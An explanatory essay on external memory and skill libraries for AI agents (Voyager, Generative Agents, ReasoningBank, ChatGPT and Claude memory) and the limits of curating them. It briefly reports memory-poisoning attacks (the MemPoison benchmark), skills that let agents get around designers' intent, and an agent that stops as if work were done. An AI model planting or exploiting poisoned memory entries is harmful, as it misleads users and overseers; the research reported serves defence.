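# Knowledge that AI agents keep outside their weights, and whether it can be curated

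## What an agent can know outside its weights

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model, unless a developer trains it again. An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act. The software gives the model a task. It then carries out each step the model proposes, such as running a command or opening a web page, and returns the result to the model, until the task is over.

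Apart from its weights, the model can use only its context, which is the text the software supplies for one answer, such as the user's request, the recent conversation and any added notes or documents. The context is gone once the answer is complete, which is why *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a paper that sorted early agent designs into a common scheme, calls language models "stateless". So that an agent can carry information from one occasion to the next, developers give it a store, a collection outside the weights that the agent can write to and later read from. The store may be a folder of text files, a database or a library of programs, and each item in it is called an entry.

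*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of such systems, illustrates the difference with an assistant that debugs a large codebase. Without a store, the assistant relearns the directory layout every Monday and may retry a fix that crashed the build on Friday. Suppose instead that an agent spends an hour on Monday finding out that the tests fail unless a database is running, and records this in a file. On Tuesday the software puts that note into the context before work starts, and the tests pass at the first attempt. The model's weights have not changed, so a copy of the same model without the file would have to spend the hour again.

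Du reports that on MemoryArena, a set of tasks in which later sessions depend on earlier ones, an agent with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, while one with only a long context completed roughly 45%. He concludes from this and similar results that adding a memory often matters more than changing the model. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, since it comes from a few comparisons, mostly of systems designed around a memory, but there is little doubt that memory helps. A longer context does not remove the need for a store, because every context has a limit and models recall material from the middle of a long one less reliably than material at either end. Adding more text can therefore make recall less reliable even when the text fits.

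### The agent loop

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, write the whole arrangement in two lines:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(u_t,\ W_t,\ R(M_t, u_t)\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathrm{WRITE}(M_t,\ W_t,\ u_t,\ a_t)$$

The letter $t$ counts turns of the conversation. At turn $t$ the user makes a request $u_t$ and the agent gives an answer $a_t$. $W_t$ is the working context, the recent turns of the current session, and $M_t$ is everything in the store. $R$ picks out the entries of $M_t$ that bear on the request. $\pi_\theta$ is the model, with $\theta$ standing for its weights. In words: the answer depends on the request, the current conversation and whatever entries the software has retrieved; after the answer, a write step updates the store. (The context in the full sense is all three inputs of the first line together.)

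If Monday and Tuesday are one turn each, then on Monday $M_1$ is empty, $R$ returns nothing, and the agent learns about the database slowly. The write step then adds the note, which gives $M_2$. On Tuesday the user makes the same request in a fresh session. The function $\pi_\theta$ is the same as before, but one of its inputs now contains the note, so the answer can differ. Only the store has a subscript $t$, because it changes from turn to turn and the weights do not. The agent's knowledge on a given day depends on both $\theta$ and $M_t$, so a developer who has examined only the weights, or only the text they were trained on, has examined only part of that knowledge.

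The answer $a_t$ also appears on the right-hand side of the second line, so what the agent does affects what goes into the store, and the store affects what the agent does next. Du's version of the loop adds the agent's goals, feedback from its surroundings and a reward signal. Du sees this circularity as both the power and the weakness of such systems, warning that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream."

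Writing to memory usually involves more than appending an entry. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides it into formation and evolution. Formation selects what seems worth keeping from the latest outputs and observations. Evolution merges the result with older entries, resolves contradictions and discards what has little use. The raw material is often a trajectory, the full record of what the agent observed and did on one task, and the outcome.

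A developer can make these selections in advance by setting rules, such as summarising every ten turns and deleting after thirty days. Other designs give the model commands for saving and searching and leave the choice to it. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Memory*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, to train a model to decide when to store, update, summarise or discard information. They report better results than strong rival memory systems on five benchmarks of long tasks. In a system like theirs, people choose the training and the instructions but not the individual things that the agent learns.

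### Events, facts and skills

Researchers borrow their names for the kinds of entry from the psychology of human memory. Episodic memory records particular past events or attempts. Semantic memory holds general facts, which are not tied to any one occasion. Du shows how the software can turn events into a fact. From records that a user corrected the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, it may produce the entry "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY".

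That last entry is a derived entry, meaning one made from other entries. A summary of several conversations is also a derived entry. The inference behind a derived entry can be mistaken. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an industry foundation's overview of current products, points out that a user who picks Python for one prototype has not declared a lasting preference. Summaries can also lose detail. Du imagines an agent that is told on the first day never to call the production database directly. The instruction survives one round of summarising but is gone by the third, and the agent then calls the database. He says the example mirrors reported failures of chatbots and coding assistants. Tracing a bad derived entry to its root requires its provenance, the record of where it came from and which other entries went into it.

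A skill is a reusable procedure, kept as code or written instructions, and a skill library is a store of skills. An agent can run a skill directly, whereas after consulting the record of an event it still has to work out what to do. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* rates writing new procedures as "significantly riskier" than recording events or facts, because a new procedure can easily introduce bugs or let an agent get around what its designers intended. Entries of any kind may also be shared experience, meaning that one agent writes them, or writes them for one user, and another agent reads them.

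Developers were connecting models to outside text well before agents had memories of this sort. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches an encyclopedia or a company's manuals and adds the relevant passages to the context. Hu and colleagues distinguish these systems from agent memory by where the text comes from. The classical systems read static sources that people maintain, whereas an agent's memory keeps taking in the results of the agent's own actions. They concede that this distinction has blurred. Their survey also separates memory kept as text from memory kept in the weights. Text is easier to control because a person can open a single entry and read, correct or delete it, while a fact learned in training is spread over the weights and can't be handled this way.

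### Retrieval by similarity

A store soon holds more than fits in a context, so a retrieval step chooses which entries to place there. In the standard method, a separate model turns each entry into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be pictured as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The software converts the request in the same way and measures how closely its arrow aligns with each entry's. A common measure is cosine similarity. To calculate it, the software multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

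Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. The request "Why does the build fail?" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and the store holds three entries. Each embedding, drawn as an arrow, has length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing.

| Entry | Embedding | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| "On Friday the new parser version broke the build" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
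| "The tests need a running database" | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.576 + 0.224 = 0.80 |
| "The user prefers DD/MM/YYYY" | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 |

If the software fetches one entry, it fetches the note about the parser, and the other two never reach the model. If today's build fails because the database is down, the useful entry is the one that scored 0.80, which was not fetched. Du makes the same point with a user who asks "Why did that crash?" and needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may not resemble the question. A similarity search ranks text by how closely it relates to the request, not by whether it explains the failure. Designers reduce the problem by fetching several entries at once, having a model rewrite the request before the search, or adding an ordinary keyword search, which AAIF recommends for file names and error codes.

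When an agent retrieves entries by similarity, an entry has no effect until a request resembles it. A false or dangerous entry can therefore sit unread for months before it does harm, which matters to anyone who wants to check the store.

### Memory as an ordinary product feature

Commercial products now use stores of this kind. OpenAI gave ChatGPT saved memories in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in April 2025 that composes memories from many past chats without any request from the user, and designed the 2026 version for "hundreds of millions of users". The sources now include uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*. In 2025 Anthropic announced a memory tool that lets its Claude models create, read, update and delete files that persist between conversations. Its programming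 agent Claude Code starts each session with a fresh context, but by default the model writes notes for later sessions, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them are loaded each time, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. OpenAI's programming agent Codex can also turn earlier conversations into memory files, but this feature is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Skills are now just as routine. OpenAI's *Customization* lists them beside memories among the normal ways of fitting Codex to a team, and Claude Code loads a skill when the user invokes it or when the model judges it relevant.

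### What curating a training corpus relies on

Data curation means deciding what a system may learn from by selecting, filtering or removing material. Developers usually curate the training corpus, the text used to train a model's weights. Filtering removes material on a chosen topic before a model trains on it. For example, a developer who does not want a model to know how to make a nerve agent can run a program that flags documents on the subject, then train only on the rest of the corpus. For an agent, filtering also means stopping such material before it enters the store of knowledge kept outside the weights.

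Unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a system that already has it. Xie and colleagues note that privacy requirements such as the right to be forgotten prompted much of this work, and that the established methods change the weights. Those methods don't help when the weights are frozen and the unwanted information is in an external store, so they set a separate standard for stores. After a request to forget, nobody should be able to retrieve the information from the memory or infer it from what remains. Everything else should be kept, and the agent should still be able to learn similar facts in future.

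Filtering a training corpus relies on conditions that are easy to overlook. The corpus is finite, and the developer assembles it before anyone uses the model. That developer alone controls it, so a decision to drop a document is final. Each document needs only one check because it doesn't change after passing the filter. The filter will make mistakes, but the developer can estimate how many from a sample and run a better filter before training begins. Which of these conditions hold for a store that grows during use?

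An agent's store is not assembled before use. In the loop, $M_{t+1}$ is created after the answer $a_t$, so a developer can't inspect the complete store in advance but can inspect each write. Codex already does some limited filtering of this kind. According to OpenAI, it redacts secrets from the memories it generates, and an optional setting keeps any conversation that used web search or other outside tools from becoming a memory. This setting filters by source regardless of topic. It takes little compute, but it also discards whatever the agent properly learned from the web.

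A store is finite at any given moment and often small. A person could read 200 lines of notes in one sitting. But a store has no final state. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can refer to in a user's chat history, and every user has a different history.

Who controls an agent's memory varies by product. OpenAI holds ChatGPT's memories. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model only requests file operations, and the application's developer carries them out on their own storage and is responsible for the safeguards. Anthropic reports that Claude "usually refuses" to write sensitive information to these files and advises developers who want a stronger guarantee to add their own check. Claude Code and Codex keep their notes on the user's machine by default. So the company that filtered a model's training data may have little control over what an agent built on that model later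 writes down.

Checking an entry once is also unlikely to be enough, because entries change and multiply. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT's background process rewrites a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went there. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and that to erase a fact, a user has to remove the memory, the chat, and any file or connected app that contains it. An entry can also be harmless when the agent writes it and harmful later. AAIF cites MemPoison, a benchmark by Gao and colleagues with 1,227 test cases of attacks on agent memory. MemPoison found weaknesses in defences that check entries only when they are written, particularly when innocent-looking entries do damage in combination or after a later trigger.

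Information in the store can also enter the training corpus. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the relevant setting is on. A note about one conversation can therefore become training material, and whatever the next filter misses ends up in the weights.

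## Voyager: programs an agent wrote for itself in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game set in a landscape of blocks, which players dig up and turn into tools and other objects. The game sets no final goal, but players need earlier tools to get the materials for better ones. A wooden pickaxe can dig stone, a stone pickaxe can dig iron ore, and an iron pickaxe can dig diamonds. This progression is called the technology tree. In 2023 researchers at NVIDIA and four universities had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, play Minecraft by writing programs, and their software saved the programs that worked. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that the agent kept acquiring new abilities while the model's weights stayed the same. The researchers could use GPT-4 only through OpenAI's online service, so they had no access to its weights.

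Voyager is still worth studying, even though GPT-4 is several generations old, because the researchers ran it with and without its skill library and then gave the library to a different agent.

### How a program enters the library

Each round starts with a call to GPT-4 that proposes a task, a step known as the automatic curriculum. The prompt gives the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible. It also describes the agent's situation (what it carries, which blocks are nearby, its health and position) and lists the tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 must reply with one short phrase, such as an instruction to craft a particular item. The prompt rules out building tasks because Voyager works from text alone and can't see what it has built.

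In another call, GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task. The software gives it some ready-made commands for exploring, mining, crafting and smelting, and up to five programs from the library. The instructions are to make the function generic, since later functions may call it.

The software runs the function in the game and collects programming errors and messages about what went wrong in the game, such as a missing ingredient. A separate call to GPT-4 acts as a critic. It receives the task and the agent's state after the run, judges whether the task is complete, and suggests a remedy if it is not. All of this goes into the prompt for the next attempt. After four failed attempts, the software records the task as too hard for now and gets another from the curriculum.

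Voyager saves a program only after the critic approves it. The cheaper model GPT-3.5 then writes a description of the program in at most six sentences, and the software stores the program under an embedding of that description. For a new task, GPT-3.5 suggests a general way to solve it, and the software retrieves the five programs whose descriptions are closest to that suggestion and the latest feedback. In a test of 309 retrievals, the right program was among the five 96.5% of the time and ranked first 80.2% of the time.

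### From a failed attempt to a reused program

Wang and colleagues' examples cover every stage of a program's history, though they don't show the complete history of any one program. A stone shovel requires sticks, and sticks require wooden planks. GPT-4's early version of a shovel program tried to make the sticks without enough planks. Feedback from the game showed that it needed two more planks for the sticks and two more sticks for the shovel. GPT-4 then revised the program to count the agent's sticks and, if there are too few, its planks. If there are too few planks as well, the program cuts an acacia log and makes planks from it before making the sticks and the shovel. The researchers name a stone-shovel program as an example of what the library stores.

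The clearest example of reuse is `smeltFiveRawIron`, a program that turns raw iron into the ingots that iron tools require. It checks whether the agent is carrying a furnace and, if not, calls `craftFurnace`, an earlier program in the library. Then it finds an empty space beside the agent, puts the furnace there and smelts five pieces of iron with coal. GPT-4 needed only one line to reuse everything the agent had worked out about making furnaces. Those instructions exist only in `craftFurnace`, so if someone deleted it, `smeltFiveRawIron` would fail whenever the agent had no furnace.

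### What the library contributed

The researchers compared Voyager with three general agent designs: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions; Reflexion, which adds written reflections on failures; and AutoGPT, which splits a goal into subgoals. No one had built these for Minecraft, so the researchers adapted them. Each agent had three runs of up to 160 prompting iterations. An iteration is roughly one round of asking the model for code and running it. Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents, and travelled 2.3 times as far. ReAct and Reflexion never made a wooden tool. The table shows how many iterations the remaining agents took, on average, to reach each level of the technology tree.

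| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |

The paper's best-known figure, that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster, compares the top and bottom rows. That speedup can't be credited to the library, because AutoGPT also lacked the automatic curriculum and the critic. The middle row is a fairer comparison, and it shows that the library made little difference to the early levels. With the library, Voyager reached iron about eight iterations sooner, but results varied by about that much between runs. Only Voyager with its library reached diamond, and it did so once, which is too little evidence to draw a conclusion from.

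The library's effect became clearer later in a run, when the count of new items levelled off for the agent without it. Other parts of the system also had large effects. Replacing the curriculum with tasks in random order cut the number of items by 93%, and removing the critic cut it by 73%.

They then tested whether the library was useful in a newly generated world. The agent started with an empty inventory and had three attempts at each of four tasks it had not seen before, with a limit of 50 iterations. The cells show average iterations, with the number of successful attempts in brackets.

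| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 19 (3) | 18 (3) | 21 (3) | 18 (3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2) | 30 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1) | 30 (1) | none (0) | 30 (2) |
| AutoGPT | none (0) | none (0) | none (0) | none (0) |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it. The library mainly made Voyager faster, reducing the number of iterations by 22% to 47%, depending on the task.

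### The library in another agent

AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts without Voyager's library and succeeded in four of 12 with it. If the library made no difference and four of the 24 attempts were going to succeed anyway, all four would fall among the attempts with the library about one time in 21. The result is suggestive, but the sample is small.

If the effect is real, knowledge moved from one agent to another as a collection of files. AutoGPT ran on GPT-4 with the same weights before and after. Only its store changed, and it went from failing every task to sometimes making a compass. Anyone with a copy of the files could have made that change. People now do much the same thing when they install skills that strangers have published.

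Both agents in the test used the same model and the same commands for controlling the game, so the test doesn't show that a different model could have used the programs. AutoGPT with the library succeeded four times, while Voyager without it succeeded 11 times. On these tasks, Voyager's way of working, including the critic, mattered more than its stored programs.

### What GPT-4 already knew

Much of the agent's knowledge of Minecraft came from training, which would help explain those 11 successes without a library. Wang and colleagues say that the curriculum draws on the "internet-scale knowledge" in GPT-4. They gave GPT-3.5 the option of consulting a Minecraft wiki, but found this unnecessary because the model "already possesses a good understanding" of how the game works. In one example, GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", and the game returned only an error that no such item existed.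 GPT-4 then wrote a program for a wooden axe. Since the error didn't mention a wooden axe, the correct name must have come from the model or from other text in its prompt.

The researchers also contributed knowledge. They wrote in the prompt that iron ore is usually underground and pigs are usually on the surface, and they supplied a smelting command that handles the details of operating a furnace.

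The library mostly held versions of GPT-4's own knowledge that had worked in the game. GPT-4's recall was unreliable. It proposed a copper sword, which the game did not then contain, and it tended to use cobblestone as fuel, though it does not burn. Feedback from the game corrected some of these mistakes, and a stored program kept the agent from repeating them. But the researchers never gave the library to a model that knew nothing about Minecraft, so their results cannot show whether an external store could replace knowledge that a developer had filtered out of training.

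The programs also depend on the model's ability to write code. With GPT-4 writing them, the agent collected 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5. A newer model does not always do better. In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) reran Voyager with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The agent took 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe, compared with 6 in the original, and made an iron pickaxe in two of three runs, compared with all three in the original. They suspect that the prompts suited GPT-4 better. The comparison is rough because it had only three runs, but it is a reason not to assume that Voyager's numbers hold for skill libraries in general.

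### When skills carry over to new tasks

Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test of that wider question in *Break It Down, Pass It On*. They gave 11 models three sets of long tasks: 417 in simulated apps such as shopping and music services (AppWorld), 300 in office software (OfficeBench), and 92 in data science (KramaBench). Each agent wrote skills as it worked and retrieved up to five at a time for later tasks.

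The researchers varied the size of the skills. One agent worked through each task in a single run and wrote one skill for the whole task, while the other divided the task into subtasks and wrote a skill for each. In one example, the user wants to order all the weightlifting benches in a shopping cart. The whole-task agent wrote a single function that removes everything else from the cart, chooses a payment card and an address, and places the order. The subtask agent wrote separate functions for logging in, removing unwanted items from the cart and placing the order.

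They also varied the format, so that an agent stored either text notes or Python functions. Each agent also ran with no skills at all. These are the average success rates over all models and task sets, in per cent:

| Agent | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-task skills | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| Subtask skills | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

Whole-task skills made the agent worse than having no skills, while subtask skills helped a little. Text skills did better than code skills for both whole tasks and subtasks. The averages are close, each with a margin of error of about two points, but the pattern held when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on four of the models with the tasks in a different order. Dividing the work into subtasks also helped by itself, since the agent that did so was ahead even without skills.

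To find out whether the skills or the agent made the difference, the researchers ran a test similar to Voyager's with AutoGPT. With two of the models, they gave the whole-task agent the library that the subtask agent had written. It scored 9.9 points higher on average than with its own library. On AppWorld, it scored 12.4 points higher than with no skills, whereas its own library had lowered its score. This is better evidence than Voyager's four successes in 12 that a library can improve an agent that did not write it.

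A skill library can also make an agent perform much worse. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, completed 27.3% of the AppWorld tasks with no skills but only 1.0% with whole-task code. In 69% of the tasks it ended within two steps, because it called a retrieved function once and then stopped as if the work were done. Whole-task skills mainly helped models that were weak to begin with. For example, the much larger Qwen3-235B rose from 7.4% to 18.0% on AppWorld with text notes. Text usually worked better than code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77.5% of AppWorld tasks with subtask code, 72.4% with subtask text and 68.3% with no skills.

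The poor results for whole-task code probably don't contradict Voyager, even though it also stored code and wrote one program per task. Voyager's curriculum proposed small tasks, such as crafting one item, so its programs were closer in size to the subtask skills. Its critic also kept most failures out of the library. Feng and colleagues stored skills whether or not the agent had solved the task, and about three quarters or more of the skills in every condition came from unsolved tasks. Storing failures may have caused some of the harm they measured, but it doesn't explain the gap between whole-task and subtask skills, because both drew on failed tasks at similar rates.

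### A score for useful skills

Feng and colleagues propose a way to estimate how useful a skill will be before any agent retrieves it. Let $c_1, \dots, c_N$ be the cosine similarities between the skill's description and the instructions for $N$ tasks. The score multiplies two quantities:

$$\text{specificity} = \Pr\big[\max_j c_j \ge \cos(t_i, t_k)\big]$$

$$\text{abstractness} = \frac{\exp H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(c/0.1)\big)}{N}$$

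Specificity is the chance that the skill is at least as close to its nearest task as two randomly chosen tasks, $t_i$ and $t_k$, are to each other. It is near zero for a skill that resembles none of the tasks. Abstractness measures how widely the skill applies. The softmax function turns the skill's similarities to the tasks into shares that add up to 1, and the entropy $H$ rises as those shares become more even. With 100 tasks, abstractness ranges from 0.01, when one task has the whole share and $\exp H$ is 1, to 1, when the skill is equally close to every task and $\exp H$ is 100.

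A note that applies to only one purchase scores low on abstractness, and advice too vague to resemble any task scores low on specificity. The researchers ranked tasks by the average score of the skills retrieved for them. For the subtask agent, success rose from 22.8% in the lowest group to 31.0% in the highest. They also split libraries at the median score and ran the same tasks with each half. The higher-scoring half did better in all six comparisons, though sometimes by less than a point.

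Someone maintaining a store could use the score to discard skills likely to hinder the agent. The score doesn't help find dangerous skills, because a widely applicable method for stealing passwords could score very well. It also relies on the description, so it would miss a program that does something other than what its description claims. Feng and colleagues leave detecting malicious skills to future work.

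### Can people curate a library by reading it?

Wang and colleagues describe Voyager's skills as interpretable, which suggests an argument for keeping knowledge in code. A reviewer can open and change a program individually, as with any text entry but unlike knowledge in the weights. Because programs call each other by name, the reviewer can also find everything that depends on a deleted one. In the 2026 study, the memory software automatically deletes any function that fails to load, then deletes the functions that call it.

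The argument is a good one for a single program. Voyager's library contained a function called `craftWoodenPlanks` that first looks for a log in the agent's inventory and records its wood type. If there is no log, the function mines one but doesn't record its type. It then uses the empty record to decide which planks to make, so the crafting step has no item to make and the function fails. A careful reader can find this mistake in a minute, but the critic's test missed it, presumably because the agent was already carrying a log when the program ran.

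The same mistake shows why reading programs one at a time isn't enough. Any larger program that calls `craftWoodenPlanks` will work or fail depending on what the agent is carrying, so its reviewer has to know about the fault in `craftWoodenPlanks` and foresee when it will matter.

Two programs can also do damage together even when each works as described. Feng and colleagues print one shopping function that deletes every cart item whose name does not contain a given keyword, and another that orders whatever is in the cart, using the first payment card that has not expired. If an agent runs them in that order but leaves the keyword blank by mistake, the first function deletes nothing, because in Python every string contains the empty string, and the second buys the entire cart. With a misspelled keyword, the first function would empty the cart instead. A reviewer cannot tell from the code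 which keyword a future agent will supply.

A person could read all 100 programs in a library, but could not review the more than 75 million possible sets of five that could be placed in the context. Most of those sets will never occur, and most that do will be harmless. However, an agent can also write new code that combines the retrieved programs in ways that none of them specifies.

Running a program can have effects that its code doesn't show. The smelting program puts down a furnace but has no instruction to pick it up again. Voyager's surrounding software does that after each program finishes. Someone who read only the library would wrongly expect the agent to leave its furnaces behind. This hardly matters in Minecraft, but Wang and colleagues warn that using the method on physical robots would require safety constraints set by people.

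Text skills are easier to read than programs, but their effect depends on how a model interprets them. One text skill from the shopping example is described as completing a task "by placing an order for items in Amazon cart", but its procedure contains only the command that declares the task finished. The software searches for skills by description, so it is likely to retrieve this one when a user wants to place an order, and an agent that followed it literally would stop without buying anything. A reviewer can check a function by running it on test cases, but would have to test a note with every model that may read it. This is a problem for curators because text was also the format that helped more on average in 2026.

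Automatic checks can do some of this work for reviewers, but they also make mistakes. Smyth and Suglia gave Voyager screenshots so that it could attempt building tasks, and it completed an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 iterations. In a separate test of 50 attempts at set structures, they checked the critic's verdicts by hand. The critic approved 20 attempts, but two of those, both pyramids, were wrong, so a library that accepted everything it approved would have stored two faulty programs. The original critic sometimes rejected successes, for instance by failing to recognise that spider string meant the agent had killed a spider.

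Even a reviewer who foresaw every combination of programs could remove only what is in the library. In the new-world test, Voyager could still make a diamond pickaxe without its library. GPT-4 wrote the programs again from what it already knew and succeeded in two of three attempts, taking 36 iterations instead of 19.

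## Generative Agents and ReasoningBank: records of events and lessons drawn from them

Voyager could test a program by running it in the game. Most agent memories hold plain text, which can't be run, so their designers need other ways to decide what to keep and what to fetch. An early and influential approach was to keep everything and rank it later. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a small town, Smallville, inside a video game and gave it 25 characters, each controlled by GPT-3.5. The researchers wrote one paragraph about each character's job and acquaintances, and the software split it into the character's first memories. It then added an entry for each thing the character did or saw, such as "The refrigerator is empty". Park and colleagues call this record the memory stream. Each entry consists of a text and the times it was created and last retrieved.

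### Choosing which events to recall

To choose which entries to place in the context, the software gives each one a score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency falls by 0.5% for each hour of game time since the last retrieval, so after $h$ hours it is $0.995^h$. The model assigns importance as a whole number from 1 to 10 when the software creates the entry. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry and the current situation. The software then rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the entries becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights $\alpha$ to 1, so the score is the sum of the three rescaled quantities.

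In this invented example, someone asks Klaus, a student, about his plans for Valentine's Day, and his stream holds three entries. The rescaled values are in brackets.

| Entry | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Isabella invited Klaus to a party at the cafe" | 40 | 0.818 (0) | 5 (0.8) | 0.80 (1) | 1.80 |
| "Klaus is writing a research paper" | 10 | 0.951 (0.75) | 6 (1) | 0.35 (0.25) | 2.00 |
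| "The refrigerator is empty" | 1 | 0.995 (1) | 1 (0) | 0.20 (0) | 1.00 |

If there is room for only one entry, the software fetches the one about the research paper, although the invitation is much more relevant to the question. The invitation's recency score had fallen by less than a fifth, but it was the lowest of the three, so rescaling set it to 0.

Suppose the stream also holds an entry about buying bread, last retrieved 200 hours ago, with importance 2 and relevance 0.25. Its recency of 0.367 is the lowest in the stream, so it is scaled to 0. The invitation's score rises to 2.52 and the research paper's only to 2.18, so the software now fetches the invitation. The bread entry scores 0.28 and has almost no chance of reaching the context, yet deleting it would change what Klaus recalls. One deletion will rarely matter this much in a stream of thousands of entries, but a curator can't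 assume that removing a rarely retrieved entry leaves retrieval of the others unchanged.

Retrieving an entry also resets its recency score, so an entry that the agent uses often stays easy to find, even if it is false. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

### Reflections that cite their evidence

Characters that could draw only on observations made shallow choices. When a user asked Klaus which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, the model picked Wolfgang, a neighbour in his dormitory, because the two met most often, though they only ever passed each other in the building. A better answer required a conclusion drawn from several observations.

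The software therefore has the model write derived entries, called reflections, whenever the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, roughly two or three times a day. The model first reads the 100 latest entries and proposes three questions that they could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about. The software uses each question as a search query. The model then draws five conclusions from the retrieved entries and cites the numbers of the entries that support each one. One conclusion was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification "(because of 1, 2, 8, 15)". The software stores this sentence in the stream with pointers to the cited entries. Later reflections can cite earlier ones, which produces a tree with observations at the bottom. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who also does research.

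Park and colleagues had 100 people rank answers from different versions of the characters by believability, then converted the rankings into chess-style ratings. The full version scored 29.89, the version without reflections 26.88, and people paid to write in character 22.95. The judges could see the character's memories, but they rated only believability, so a high score doesn't show that a character's conclusions were correct.

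### How news spread through the town

At the start, only Sam's stream recorded that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella's recorded her plan for a Valentine's Day party. The researchers let the simulation run for two game days without intervening, then asked all 25 characters what they knew. Eight knew about the candidacy and 13 about the party, counting Sam and Isabella. Besides Isabella, 12 characters had heard about the party, and five of them came. Of the other seven, three said they had conflicting commitments, and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go.

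The researchers could check these answers because the software had kept the raw record. For every character that claimed to know the news, they found the source conversation in its stream. They also asked the characters which of the others they knew, and found that six of 453 answers (1.3%) had no basis in the record. A curator could trace the party news from stream to stream in the same way, but deleting it at the source would by then leave entries about it in 12 other streams.

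A record of a real event can still contain a false statement. Isabella said that Sam was going to make an announcement the next day, though the two had never discussed one. If she told a neighbour this, the neighbour's memory stream would contain an accurate record of the conversation that included her false claim. Park and colleagues don't report an invention spreading this way, but they warn that a carefully designed conversation might convince an agent that something happened when it didn't.

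Some of the errors came from the model's weights rather than from any entry recorded in the town. One character described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, which an economist of that name published in the 18th century.

### From records to written lessons

Reflections in Smallville describe people, but other researchers used the same idea to make agents better at tasks. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model read the trajectory of each failed attempt and write down what to do differently, then put up to three of these notes in the context for the next attempt. Over repeated trials, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text game. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the notes improved accuracy by eight percentage points more than showing the agent its latest trajectory did, which suggests that a lesson can help an agent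 more than the record it was drawn from.

Those notes were used only for retrying the same task. In *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote rules for use on other tasks by comparing a failed attempt with a successful one or looking for patterns across several successes. It could also edit existing rules and vote for or against them. Each new rule starts with a count of two, which rises with each edit or vote in favour and falls with each vote against. The software deletes a rule when its count reaches zero.

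### Lessons without an answer key

Developers usually know the right answers when they test an agent, but a deployed agent has to estimate for itself whether it succeeded before it can learn from an attempt. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory designed for agents that receive tasks one after another without the correct answers.

After each task, the same language model that ran the agent judges the attempt, using a different prompt. It reads the user's request, the trajectory, the final state of the web page and the agent's reply, and labels the attempt a success or a failure. The prompt includes advice on what to look for. For example, if the user wanted a shop's most-searched products, the agent should have sorted the list by number of searches, and an attempt without that step has probably failed.

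The judge's verdicts matched the true results on 72.7% of a set of 187 shopping tasks, so about 51 were wrong. To see how much these errors mattered, the researchers replaced the judge's verdicts with the true results and reversed a chosen share of them at random. The agent's success rate hardly changed when between 70% and 90% of the verdicts were correct, and it was highest when all of them were.

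The verdict determines how the model writes the lessons. After a success, the instructions ask why the attempt worked and what strategy would transfer to other tasks. After a failure, they ask for the cause and a way to prevent it. The model may write at most three entries per trajectory, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the content. An entry about online orders might look like this invented one:

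| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | Use the complete history |
| Description | Summary tables may leave out older records. |
| Content | When the user asks for the first or earliest item, open the full list and go to its last page before answering. |

Ouyang and colleagues give an example where a lesson of this kind helped. Two agents had to find the date of a user's first purchase. The agent without memory looked at a table of recent orders and gave the latest date. The agent with ReasoningBank opened the full order history and found the right date.

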